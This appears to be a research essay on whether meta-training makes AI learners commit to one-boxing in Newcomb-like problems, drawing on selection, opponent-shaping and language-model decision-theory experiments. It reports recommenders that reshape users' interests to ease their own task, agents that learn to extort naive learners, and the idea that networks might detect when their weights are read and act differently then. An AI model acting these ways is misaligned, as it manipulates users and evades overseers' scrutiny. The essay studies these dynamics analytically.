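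The update would matter in counterfactual mugging. Suppose the agent evaluates a policy of paying and then sees tails. The histories with tails contribute ½ × (−100) = −50, and the histories with heads add ½ × 10,000 = 5,000 to the offset. The total is 4,950, the same as before the toss, and refusing totals 0, so the agent would still pay. However, the algorithm rescales its beliefs after each update. If it rescales them the same way for every policy, the ranking of policies doesn't change and the agent still pays. If it rescales them separately for each policy, and each policy has only one pair, the offset disappears, the update reduces to Bayes' rule, and the agent keeps its $100.

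## Experiments and models in which whole learners are selected

An early experiment came close to testing the selection argument, though it was designed to address a different concern. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when a learning system will change its own future inputs to make its task easier. A news recommender, for example, could raise its accuracy by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The researchers regarded this as a kind of cheating and tried to prevent it, in part by training learners to optimize only for the present. They then found that adding an outer loop could undo this short-sightedness.

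### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In their reinforcement learning test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. It observes nothing. At each step it cooperates or defects and receives the reward in the table.

| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Agent defected on the previous step | −½ | −1 |
| Agent cooperated on the previous step | ½ | 0 |

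Defecting always earns ½ more on the current step, but cooperating earns 1 more on the next step. An agent that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −½.

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem on another scale. Subtracting 10 from the earlier payoffs of 10, 0, 15 and 5 and dividing by 10 gives 0, −1, ½ and −½. Previous cooperation corresponds to a full box, and the agent's past self corresponds to the predictor. If the agent cooperates with a constant probability *c*, its average reward is ½*c* − ½. The slope of +½ is the sum of −½ from the current action and +1 from the previous one, just as the slope of +5 in Newcomb's problem was the sum of −5 and +10.

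Each learner had a single parameter, which set its probability of defecting. Its inner algorithm was REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with a discount factor of zero, so it credited each action only with the reward from the same step. REINFORCE learned by changing this parameter, whereas the inner learners in the two arguments learn while their weights stay fixed. The experiment is therefore evidence about what an outer loop selects, but much weaker evidence about what a network learns in context.

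The outer loop was population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. Every T steps, it ranks the learners by their reward on the last step and overwrites the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, including their weights and learning rates. It then makes small random changes to the learning rates.

The learners often came to cooperate when the outer loop was used, but almost never did without it. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners and found more cooperation in larger populations and when the outer loop ran at shorter intervals. A large population is more likely to contain a few learners that do exceptionally well by cooperating, which the outer loop can copy. Shorter intervals let it copy them more often, before the inner algorithm has pushed them back towards defection.

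### Longer horizons and correlated states

Selection may have favoured cooperation because the outer loop had a longer horizon than the inner algorithm, one that included the benefit that arrives a step late. To isolate the effect of the horizon, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second copy of REINFORCE, which adjusted the learner's weight to raise the sum of its last T rewards. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than 1. The reason is that, from a given starting state, cooperating throughout the T steps loses ½ on every step and gains 1 on every step but the first, for a net gain of T/2 − 1. This is −½ for T = 1 and 4 for T = 10.

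Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even at T = 1, where it used only one reward per learner, so a longer horizon can't explain the result. Krueger and colleagues attribute it to a correlation between a learner's policy and its state. A learner that cooperates now was probably cooperating one step earlier too, so it tends to have a higher reward, and the outer loop copies learners with higher rewards.

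They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defection. Each learner always follows its rule, there is no inner learning, and after every step the outer loop replaces the worst learner with a copy of the best. Continuing their example by hand gives the following sequence.

| Step | Reward of learner 1 | Reward of learner 2 | Reward of the other three | Replacement after the step |
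|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ (has just begun to defect) | 0 | 0 | Learner 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | −½ | ½ | 0 | Learner 1 stays a defector |
| 3 | −½ | −½ | 0 | Learner 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | −1 | −½ | 0 | Learner 1 stays a cooperator |
| 5 | 0 | −½ | 0 | Learner 2 becomes a cooperator |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Learner 2 stays a cooperator |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None needed |

Defection spreads while defectors still benefit from earlier cooperation, and then it dies out. Under the same rule, however, a lone cooperator among four defectors gets −1 on its first step, and the outer loop immediately replaces it. Selection on single steps can therefore preserve cooperation that arose by chance, but it has more trouble starting cooperation from nothing.

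A weight-reading predictor's forecast correlates with the learner's policy, but no earlier action has to cause it, so a longer horizon adds nothing unless the learner's later choices depend on its earlier ones. The lag in the table also disappears, because a learner that switches to two-boxing finds the box empty on the first trial, and a lone one-boxer among two-boxers finds it full. Selection would therefore work against the first learner and in favor of the second, for the reason already given for outer loops that compare whole weight vectors. A longer horizon does matter for predictors that keep a record of past choices.

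A further control tested correlation without any outer loop, using Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and random actions 10% of the time. The learner cooperated on about 80 to 90% of steps in three of five runs, and in ten runs out of 30. Runs of 50,000 steps gave similar results to the original runs of 3,000. In the cooperative runs, the two value estimates stayed close together, near −0.07. The cooperation came from the same cycle that kept an ε-greedy learner one-boxing in the earlier example.

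To get this result, however, Krueger and colleagues gave each learner an invented memory of having defected for a reward of −½ and set its starting state to cooperation. Without these starting conditions, Q-learning always learned to defect. It is fair to take the control as proof that a value learner can behave this way, but not as evidence that it usually does.

### Moving learners between environments

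To remove the incentive, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping. The trainer runs one copy of the environment per learner and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, which raises a competitor's score. In both of their simple tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and Q-learning never settled into cooperation. It was less effective with small populations and short intervals. With ten learners and T = 1, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

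Swapping would not prevent commitment-like behaviour when the predictor reads the learner's weights. It separates a learner from the traces of its past actions, but the predictor would still base its forecast on the current learner's weights. To prevent the behaviour, a trainer would have to give the predictor a different learner's weights.

The other simple test used supervised learning. The learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and a prediction above 0.5 for one of them removed the variation in the other on the next step. The ordinary learner again made the honest prediction, while population-based training often produced learners that accepted a larger error now for a smaller one later.

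Krueger and colleagues also built a crude model of news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With 20 recommenders and selection every ten steps, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training and changed users' interests more. At equal accuracy, it changed interests more than ordinary training only when accuracy was above about 60%, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly good before selection favours changing users' interests. Context swapping had little effect here. The copies of the environment become different over time, so the best recommendation in one may be poor in another.

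### Types that predictors recognise

In these experiments, past actions stood in for a prediction. Albert and Heiner had earlier studied selection with actual predictors, in a model they circulated in 2001 and published in 2003. The model has two populations, predictors and the people they predict. Each round of Newcomb's problem pairs one member of each population at random, and the predictor sees which type of person it faces. One type calculates expected utility using a "backtracking principle", which treats the person's choice as bearing on what the predictor has foreseen. The other type uses a "disconnection principle", which ignores the person's own predictability. Evolution favours the backtrackers, who take one box, over the other type, who take both.

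With the payoffs used so far, a backtracker earns twice as much as a two-boxer. If each type leaves offspring in proportion to its earnings, the ratio of backtrackers to two-boxers doubles every generation. A population that starts with 1% backtrackers has 91% after ten generations.

Albert and Heiner add a causal analysis to show that their result needs no unusual assumptions about causation. A person's type causes both the prediction and the choice, so the choice doesn't have to affect the earlier prediction. A network's weights play the same role as the type. But evolution in this model selects between two fixed principles, whereas the outer loop of meta-training has to find a committed procedure among all those a network could run.

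Everything depends on the predictors' ability to see types. Suppose they see a person's type in only a fraction *r* of encounters. In the rest they fill the box with some probability *q* that is the same for everybody, such as the share of one-boxers in the population. The two types then earn

one-boxer: 10*r* + (1 − *r*) × 10*q*,

two-boxer: 5*r* + (1 − *r*)(5 + 10*q*).

The difference is 10*r* − 5, so one-boxers spread only if predictors see the type more than half the time.

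| Share of encounters in which the type is visible | One-boxer's earnings if *q* = 0.5 | Two-boxer's earnings if *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 6.25 | 8.75 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |

### Evolving preferences

Economists call this kind of model the indirect evolutionary approach. Individuals act on their preferences, but material payoffs determine which preferences spread, so preferences that misrepresent an individual's material interest can do well. The value learner with an internal bonus of 6 for one-boxing is an example. It acts on the payoff of 10 plus the bonus, but the outer loop counts only the 10.

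When people know each other's preferences, evolution usually favours preferences other than plain self-interest. *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, by Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), looked for general conditions under which this happens, and tracked how the whole distribution of preferences changes over time rather than only identifying which populations are stable. When preferences are private and people are paired at random, self-interest generally wins. A taste for keeping promises changes how others treat a person only if they can see it, and otherwise it only leads that person to act against their own interest.

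Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied the cases in between. If preferences are unobservable, evolution can settle only on Nash equilibria of the material game. According to *A note on evolution of preferences*, they also found that a strict Nash equilibrium, in which anyone who switches alone does worse, can become unstable even if players only rarely see each other's preferences. The *Note* shows that this instability depends on how much each observation reveals. If players receive an almost uninformative signal of their opponents' preferences, all strict Nash equilibria are stable, however often the signal arrives.

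The earlier coordination game, in which matching on A gives each player 2 and matching on B gives each player 1, shows the difference. Suppose everyone plays B, and a new type appears that plays A when it recognises its own kind and B otherwise. If two such players recognise each other in 1% of their meetings, and never mistake another type for their own, they earn 1.01 on average against each other and 1 against everyone else. They have a small advantage from the start, and it grows as they become more common. Suppose instead that they get a signal of the other player's type in every meeting, and it is right 51% of the time. While they are rare, nearly everyone they meet plays B. In 49% of meetings they wrongly play A and get nothing, so they earn about 0.51 on average and die out.

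The one-boxers in the table needed visibility above one half because they took one box whether or not a predictor had read them. A type that could detect when it had been read, and one-boxed only then, would beat constant two-boxers by 5*r*, which is positive for any *r* above zero. If networks can detect when something is reading their weights, selection by return therefore favours those that do over those that always one-box. This is a problem for the selection argument, at least where real predictors are rare and easy to notice.

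### Opponents that learn during the lifetime

Machine learning researchers have studied selection in games with adaptive opponents more often than in games with predictors. In this work, called opponent shaping, an agent learns to influence how another agent learns. The usual test is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Two agents that each treat the other as a fixed part of the environment normally end up both defecting.

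*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which applies opponent shaping to language models, divides the methods into two groups. Methods in the first group include the opponent's learning rule in the agent's update. The best known, LOLA (2018), computes how a change in the agent's policy would alter the opponent's next learning step. Methods in the second group treat shaping as meta-learning, so the agent learns from experience how its behaviour changes the opponent.

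Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) introduced the main meta-learning method, M-FOS, in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. M-FOS treats the interaction as a larger game in which each step is a whole episode of the original game. Before each episode, a network called the meta-policy takes as input what both players did in the previous episode and chooses its player's next inner policy. Meanwhile, the opponent updates its own policy. The outer loop scores the meta-policy by its total return over the sequence of episodes (100 in the simplest games) and trains it with a policy-gradient method or a genetic algorithm.

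M-FOS learned to extort a naive learner, which follows the gradient of its own return as if the other player were fixed. An extortionate policy enforces a linear relation between the two players' rewards that favours the extortioner, but the other player still does best by cooperating. Suppose the extortioner cooperates 80% of the time after its opponent has cooperated and never after its opponent has defected. If the opponent cooperates with a constant probability *c*, it earns 0.6*c* per round and the extortioner earns 1.2*c*. The opponent's return rises with *c*, so a naive learner moves towards full cooperation, where it earns 0.6 and the extortioner earns 1.2. M-FOS behaved less steadily than this. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated reliably, and then alternated between extortion and plain defection, which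 made the learner's responses oscillate.

Extortion works because the other side adapts to it, so it resembles commitment. The extortioner must keep refusing to cooperate after a defection, even when one friendly act would restore good relations sooner. Selection for commitment therefore need not produce anything like the honesty of someone who one-boxes or pays the driver in town.

Two M-FOS agents trained against each other, by contrast, settled into reciprocity. Independent training from scratch is unstable and depends on the starting weights, so Lu and colleagues first paired each agent with naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) later trained agents on what they observe in play, again scoring them on total return over all episodes. Its method, Shaper, uses evolution strategies to train one network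 with a long memory, so its outer loop compares whole weight vectors.

### Why extortion can turn into cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, worked out when shaping leads to cooperation. With simple policies and exact gradients, they found that learning-aware agents extort naive ones and escape mutual defection even if they start from it. When two agents that have learned to extort meet, each one's policy rewards the other for cooperating more, and both become cooperative. A group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection because none of them could watch another learn. In a mixed group, the presence of naive learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to stop defecting, and the presence of other learning-aware agents gave them a reason to stop extorting.

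The same account explains why two LOLA agents cooperate when each looks ahead only a few of the other's learning steps, but both do badly when they look many steps ahead. With the longer lookahead, each effectively plans against a naive learner and tries to extort the other.

Their other contribution is a policy gradient that works from sampled play. Suppose a naive learner updates its policy after every batch of 100 parallel games. One action in one game has only about a hundredth of the influence on that update, but the new policy then affects all 100 games. An estimator that credits the action only with later rewards in its own game misses about 99% of the effect. Meulemans and colleagues instead credit it with later rewards across the whole batch. Agents trained this way extorted naive learners and cooperated with one another. The same network trained with the M-FOS rule, which gives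 too much weight to the current episode, fell into defection along with the rest of its group. (In the experiments where M-FOS had succeeded, Lu and colleagues used small policies and exact returns.)

The same pattern appeared in a game about a shared resource. Two players pick apples, which grow faster when somebody cleans a nearby river, and each can freeze the other for a while with a "zap". Agents trained with the new gradient got naive partners to do more of the cleaning and to zap less. When paired with each other, they shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by the older methods.

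In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents first shaped a naive partner into cooperating, then exploited it towards the end of the sequence of episodes. This fits the earlier analysis of a known last trial.

### Cooperation through inference in context

The systems so far include opponents that change their weights during play. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that learning in context can replace those weight changes. Their agents were small recurrent networks that played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with fixed weights. Each network played half its training games against another network in training and the rest against a simple opponent that looked only at the previous round and cooperated with randomly drawn probabilities. The networks were not told whom they were facing, so they had to infer it from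 the play.

In this mixed pool, the networks came to cooperate with each other across ten random seeds. Weis and colleagues then studied the steps of this process separately. Networks trained only against the simple opponents learned to identify each one and adapt to it within the game. When the researchers froze one of these networks and trained a new one against it, the new one learned to extort it. When two extorting networks then trained against each other, both moved towards cooperation, though some pairs trained with A2C, a standard actor-critic method, later went back to defecting.

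The inner learner is thus the one exploited. A procedure that adapts quickly gives the other side a reason to commit, and in these experiments the commitment came from the slow changes to the weights. The inheritance argument has a counterpart here. An inner learner that simply takes the best available action has no reason to refuse an extortioner's terms, so it will accept a bad bargain.

Two changes to the training each replaced cooperation with mutual defection. One left out the simple opponents, so the networks had no need to become good at adapting. The other identified each network's opponent at the start, giving it the exact probabilities of a simple opponent or a blank marker for another network. This removed the need to infer whom it faced, and with it the in-context adaptation that made the networks open to influence. The second result does not show that access to an opponent's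 policy prevents cooperation, because the networks had access only to the simple opponents' policies, not to each other's.

### What the other side could read

The shaping experiments differ in what the outer loop selected and in how much the other side knew.

| Work | What the outer loop selected | What it scored | What the other side responded to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, simple games | A meta-policy that picks an inner policy for each episode | Total return over 100 episodes | The full inner policy, but not the weights of the meta-policy |
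| Meulemans and colleagues, sampled play | A network whose memory spans several episodes | Total return over those episodes | Actions in past games |
| Weis and colleagues | A network that adapts within one game | Return over 100 rounds | Actions so far in the same game |

The simple games of Lu and colleagues come closest to including a predictor that reads weights. In them, a naive learner computes its update from the exact return, which depends on every probability in the other player's inner policy, including its responses to situations that never arise. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS can take either the players' policy parameters or their past play as input. But the meta-policy outputs the inner policy, so the inner policy is an action for the outer loop, and the standard gradient estimate includes the opponent's response as an ordinary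 consequence of that action. If the opponent read the meta-policy's own weights, the estimate would again be missing a term.

For the same reason, the inner learner in these experiments need not be updateless, or even evidential, to cooperate. It can do so by comparing options by their later effects, as it could with a predictor that learns from past choices. These results support the longer horizon that Krueger and colleagues describe, but mostly don't test their correlation mechanism.

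Weis and colleagues' second training method comes closer to using correlation. It trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own moves. For each possible move, the network simulates the next 15 rounds, and the agent favours moves with better simulated returns. The simulation predicts the other player's simultaneous move given the agent's own, so if similar agents tend to move alike, cooperating counts as evidence that the other will cooperate too. The method draws on *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which presents a theory of agents that are uncertain about their own behaviour and must predict it along with everything else. According to that theory, such agents can reason about others that run similar algorithms, and can cooperate in ways that are impossible for agents that treat themselves as separate from their environment. In the mixed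 pool, however, A2C agents also learned to cooperate without modelling themselves this way, so self-prediction wasn't necessary for the result. The experiment doesn't show how much it contributed.

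## Which argument holds under which training conditions

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that every lifetime contains a predictor. Meta-training would more plausibly mix a few such lifetimes into many ordinary ones, where taking the second box adds 5. Which argument holds in a mixture depends a good deal on whether the network can recognise the predictor and on what it already does when training begins.

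### A mixture of tasks

Suppose a share *e* of lifetimes contain a predictor that reads the network's probability of one-boxing. In the rest, a fair coin decides whether the opaque box holds 10 or nothing, so one-boxing yields 5 on average and two-boxing yields 10. A network that cannot tell the two kinds of lifetime apart must treat them alike. Compared with always two-boxing, always one-boxing gains 5 per trial with a predictor and loses 5 per trial without one. The net gain is 5*e* − 5(1 − *e*) = 10*e* − 5, so committing to one-boxing yields more on average only if *e* exceeds one half.

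A network that recognises the predictor can one-box in lifetimes with a predictor and two-box in the others. Like the type in the evolutionary model that detects when a predictor has read it, such a network beats a constant two-boxer however rare predictors are, here by 5*e*. But the gain shrinks as *e* does, which slows training. The last column of the table gives the number of generations these networks need to grow from 1% of the population to half, if the others always two-box and the outer loop copies whole networks in proportion to their earnings.

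| Share of lifetimes with a predictor | Always one-box | Always two-box | One-box only with a predictor | Generations from 1% to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.05 | 9.95 | 10 | 917 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 10 | 8 |

Chance makes the difference between two networks harder to detect, because the coin gives the reward in an ordinary trial a standard deviation of 5. An outer loop has to run each network for roughly 2/*e*² trials before the expected difference of 5*e* is as large as its standard error, which means 200 trials at *e* = 0.1 and 20,000 at *e* = 0.01. A trainer could remove most of this noise by giving both networks the same coin tosses, or could include more predictors instead.

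None of this helps if the outer loop uses the score-function gradient and earlier choices don't affect later forecasts. The gradient estimate then pushes towards two-boxing with a strength of 5 in both ordinary lifetimes and those with a predictor. The result therefore doesn't depend on the share *e*, and even a network that recognises the predictor perfectly learns to take both boxes.

### Recognising the predictor

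A cue that usually appears when a predictor is present can still be useless if predictors are rare. Suppose predictors are in 1% of lifetimes, and the network notices a cue in 90% of those and in 5% of the others. One-boxing whenever the cue appears gains an average of 5 × 0.009 = 0.045 per trial from lifetimes with predictors and loses 5 × 0.0495 = 0.248 from those without. Only about 15% of the cue's appearances involve a predictor, and one-boxing gives a net gain only if more than half do. For that, the cue would have to appear in fewer than 0.91% of the lifetimes without predictors.

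An inner learner can also find out from its context, which records what happened in earlier trials. One such learner might one-box until it first finds the box empty, then take both boxes for the rest of the lifetime. A predictor that reads the weights and the context can predict that the learner will one-box, so it fills the box every time and the learner never switches. In a lifetime governed by the coin, the learner one-boxes in two trials on average before it switches, and loses 10 by doing so.

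Over 100 trials, this learner earns 500 more than a constant two-boxer if there is a predictor, and about 10 less if there is none. It therefore earns more on average once *e* exceeds about 2%. With ten trials per lifetime the threshold is about 17%, and with a single trial it is again one half. Long lifetimes make unmarked predictors much less of an obstacle to the selection argument. The learner still uses its context only to work out which task it faces, which an updateless learner can do.

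The result depends on the ordinary tasks. If the box were always full in those tasks, finding it full would be no evidence of a predictor, and the learner would have to take both boxes once to find out whether one was present. A total of 15 would mean there was no predictor, and a total of 5 would mean there was one and that the learner had lost 5 by testing.

### Starting from a TD learner

Weights that already run TD learning in context might move towards commitment under further training. The known theorem about weights that training never leaves covers only value estimation, without actions or predictors, so it gives no reason to expect these weights to stay where they are. Whether they move depends largely on how the network turns its value estimates into choices.

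The learner from the earlier lifetime of five blocks of 20 trials chooses by softmax at a falling temperature. Here, the weights also add an internal bonus to the reward for one-boxing. The comparison is a greedy learner that mixes evenly in the first block, then takes whichever action has the higher estimate, including the bonus. A predictor is present throughout.

| Bonus for one-boxing | Lifetime earnings of the softmax learner | Lifetime earnings of the greedy learner |
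|---|---|---|
| 0 | 623 | 550 |
| 1 | 635 | 550 |
| 4 | 707 | 550 |
| 6 | 793 | 950 |
| 10 | 877 | 950 |

Every increase in the bonus raises the softmax learner's earnings, so an outer loop that measures earnings correctly can build the bonus up in small steps. A bonus of 1 or 4 doesn't change the greedy learner's earnings, because two-boxing still has the higher estimate. Its earnings jump when the bonus passes 5 but are flat on either side of the jump. An outer loop would have to make a large change to the weights, probably by luck, to reach the higher earnings that commitment brings.

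A bonus or a reflex changes only an offset and leaves the TD procedure intact. A planner would have to compare whole blocks instead of single actions, and a network with only part of what this requires earns no more reward than a network with none of it. An outer loop that starts from a TD learner therefore seems likely to find a bonus or a reflex long before it finds a new procedure, though I know of no measurement of this.

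Sampling more actions does not solve this problem. A learner that one-boxes with probability 0.5 will one-box ten times in a row in about one lifetime in 1,024. The predictor read the probability of 0.5 before each of those trials, so it filled the box only half the time, and the run earns 50 on average, compared with the learner's usual total of 75. Training therefore makes such runs rarer, even though their actions are identical to those of a learner that one-boxes reliably. An outer loop can measure the payoff of reliable one-boxing only by sampling weights that one-box reliably.

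### Which traits spread

Recent work on language models treats questions of this kind as a branch of population genetics. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the average level T of any trait changes in a training step by

ΔT = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω Δ*s*],

which is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Here *s* is the amount of the trait in an output, and ω is the output's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when outputs with the trait gain probability. The other term covers changes in how much of the trait a given output has, and it is zero for a trait that anybody can read off the output, such as one-boxing.

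The equation holds for any population, but in Newcomb's problem the choice of population determines whether the share of one-boxing rises or falls. Suppose each training step multiplies a member's probability by 1 + 0.01 times its credit. If the members are the single choices of one network with *p* = 0.5, one-boxing has an average credit of −2.5, and its share falls from 0.5 to 0.4875 in one step. If the members are whole networks, half of them constant one-boxers who earn 10 and half constant two-boxers who earn 5, the one-boxers have a credit of +2.5, and their share rises from 0.5 to 0.5125.

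Soubki and colleagues also tested how a trait can spread without being the target of the reward. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggested answer in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. A habit of taking whatever adds 5 could similarly spread from ordinary tasks to tasks with a predictor, and so could a habit of one-boxing in the opposite direction. In a simpler simulation with 512 prompts and 16 actions per prompt, a trait that went with high reward could not spread if no action had it.

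Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Varied training tasks may create one such pressure, because training can reinforce a transferable strategy, such as reasoning about how to earn reward, in every environment, but reinforces a skill useful in only one environment only there.

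Variety among predictor tasks could favour either a general planner or the causal habit. Suppose 10% of training consists of predictor tasks, in 20 equally common kinds with the same stakes. A reflex that fits one kind gains 5 × 0.1/20 = 0.025 per trial, while a procedure that handles all 20 gains 0.5. Variety therefore favours something like a planner over a collection of reflexes, provided that the outer loop credits commitment and some version of the planner already exists. If the outer loop leaves out the environment term, variety strengthens the causal habit instead, because comparing actions with the prediction held fixed earns credit in all 20 kinds and in the other 90% of training. A general tendency to seek reward does not determine which procedure the network uses, since a network that reasons about how to earn the most can still compare either actions or policies.

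### What language models choose

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable language models leaned more towards evidential decision theory when answering Newcomb-like questions. Their questions now form a benchmark called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers and test whether a model understands the decision theories. Guessing would score 40% on these. Another 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to one-box, and have no correct answer. A model can therefore do very well on DTBench whether it favours evidential or causal decision theory.

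The trend seems to have continued. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 in which Anthropic again found that capability correlated with attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory.

Their own experiments, from August 2026, looked at choices instead of opinions. They put nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told each how similar its co-player was, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of samples at a similarity of 80% and in none at higher levels, which no standard decision theory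 would recommend. (Each figure rests on only ten samples.)

Many of the models' written explanations treat the score as the probability that the other player makes the same choice. Suppose each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. If the co-player copies the model with probability *x* and otherwise defects, cooperating earns 2*x* − 1 on average and defecting earns 0, so cooperating is better when *x* is above 50%. If the co-player otherwise does the opposite, the threshold is 75%. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the explanations, the first far more often.

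They use this reasoning to define an equilibrium concept in which a player who considers switching strategy expects a similar player to switch too with probability *b*. At *b* = 0, the concept reduces to Nash equilibrium, which corresponds roughly to a stable policy. At *b* = 1, only the best policy for everyone to share qualifies, which corresponds roughly to an ex ante optimal policy. With the payoffs above, mutual defection is an equilibrium when *b* ≤ ½, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when *b* ≥ ½.

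Some of the behaviour looks more like a response to a cue than a calculation. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated even when they were told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the same measure was described as measuring difference instead of similarity.

These results do not support the selection argument. Language models learn from text that includes debate about Newcomb's problem, and a model may repeat whichever side is more persuasive or more common. Developers then train it further on conversations and tasks, and outsiders rarely know which of these involved copies or predictors. A correlation with capability fits several explanations, including that better reasoners follow the evidential argument more easily. The prompts contain no history of rewards,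 so they do not engage an inner learner in the sense both arguments require. Cooperation with a near-copy is compatible with both evidential and updateless reasoning, so a model that always cooperates might still refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

Comparing one model before and after known training is more informative. In the Kimi K2.6 experiment, the researchers scored each sampled choice by how it would do against the other choices in its group, using the payoffs just given. If a share *x* of a large group cooperates, a cooperator earns 2*x* − 1 and a defector earns 2*x*. Defection therefore always gets more credit, even though it lowers everyone's earnings, as in Newcomb's problem. As defection spreads, the group's average earnings, which equal *x*, fall to zero. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. Kundu and colleagues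 found that the same model cooperated fully at high similarity, so this kind of training can apparently work against a disposition that a model already has.

### The experiment that is missing

No one appears to have published an experiment that meta-trains an in-context learner to maximize return against a predictor that reads the learner's weights. The closest experiments replace the predictor with the agent's own past action, an opponent that sees only the agent's moves, or a copy of the model.

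A small recurrent network would be enough for such an experiment. It could play lifetimes of Newcomb's problem while the trainer varies the share of predictors and whether the context identifies them. One group of networks would learn by policy gradient and another by evolution strategies, with the predictor forecasting each perturbed copy separately. Lifetimes would have to end at random, and some networks should start with weights that already implement TD learning.

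Suppose every lifetime contains a predictor that reads only probabilities. According to the calculations, a network without memory of its own choices will then learn to two-box if trained by policy gradient and to one-box if trained by evolution strategies, even though any given policy gets the same reward under both methods. If the networks trained by evolution strategies also two-box, the most likely error would be in the premise that training can find committed procedures, and the networks that started from TD learning would show how much the starting point matters. If they one-box, the experimenter can freeze the weights and vary the amount in the transparent box to find out whether the networks are planners, reflexes or value learners with a bonus.
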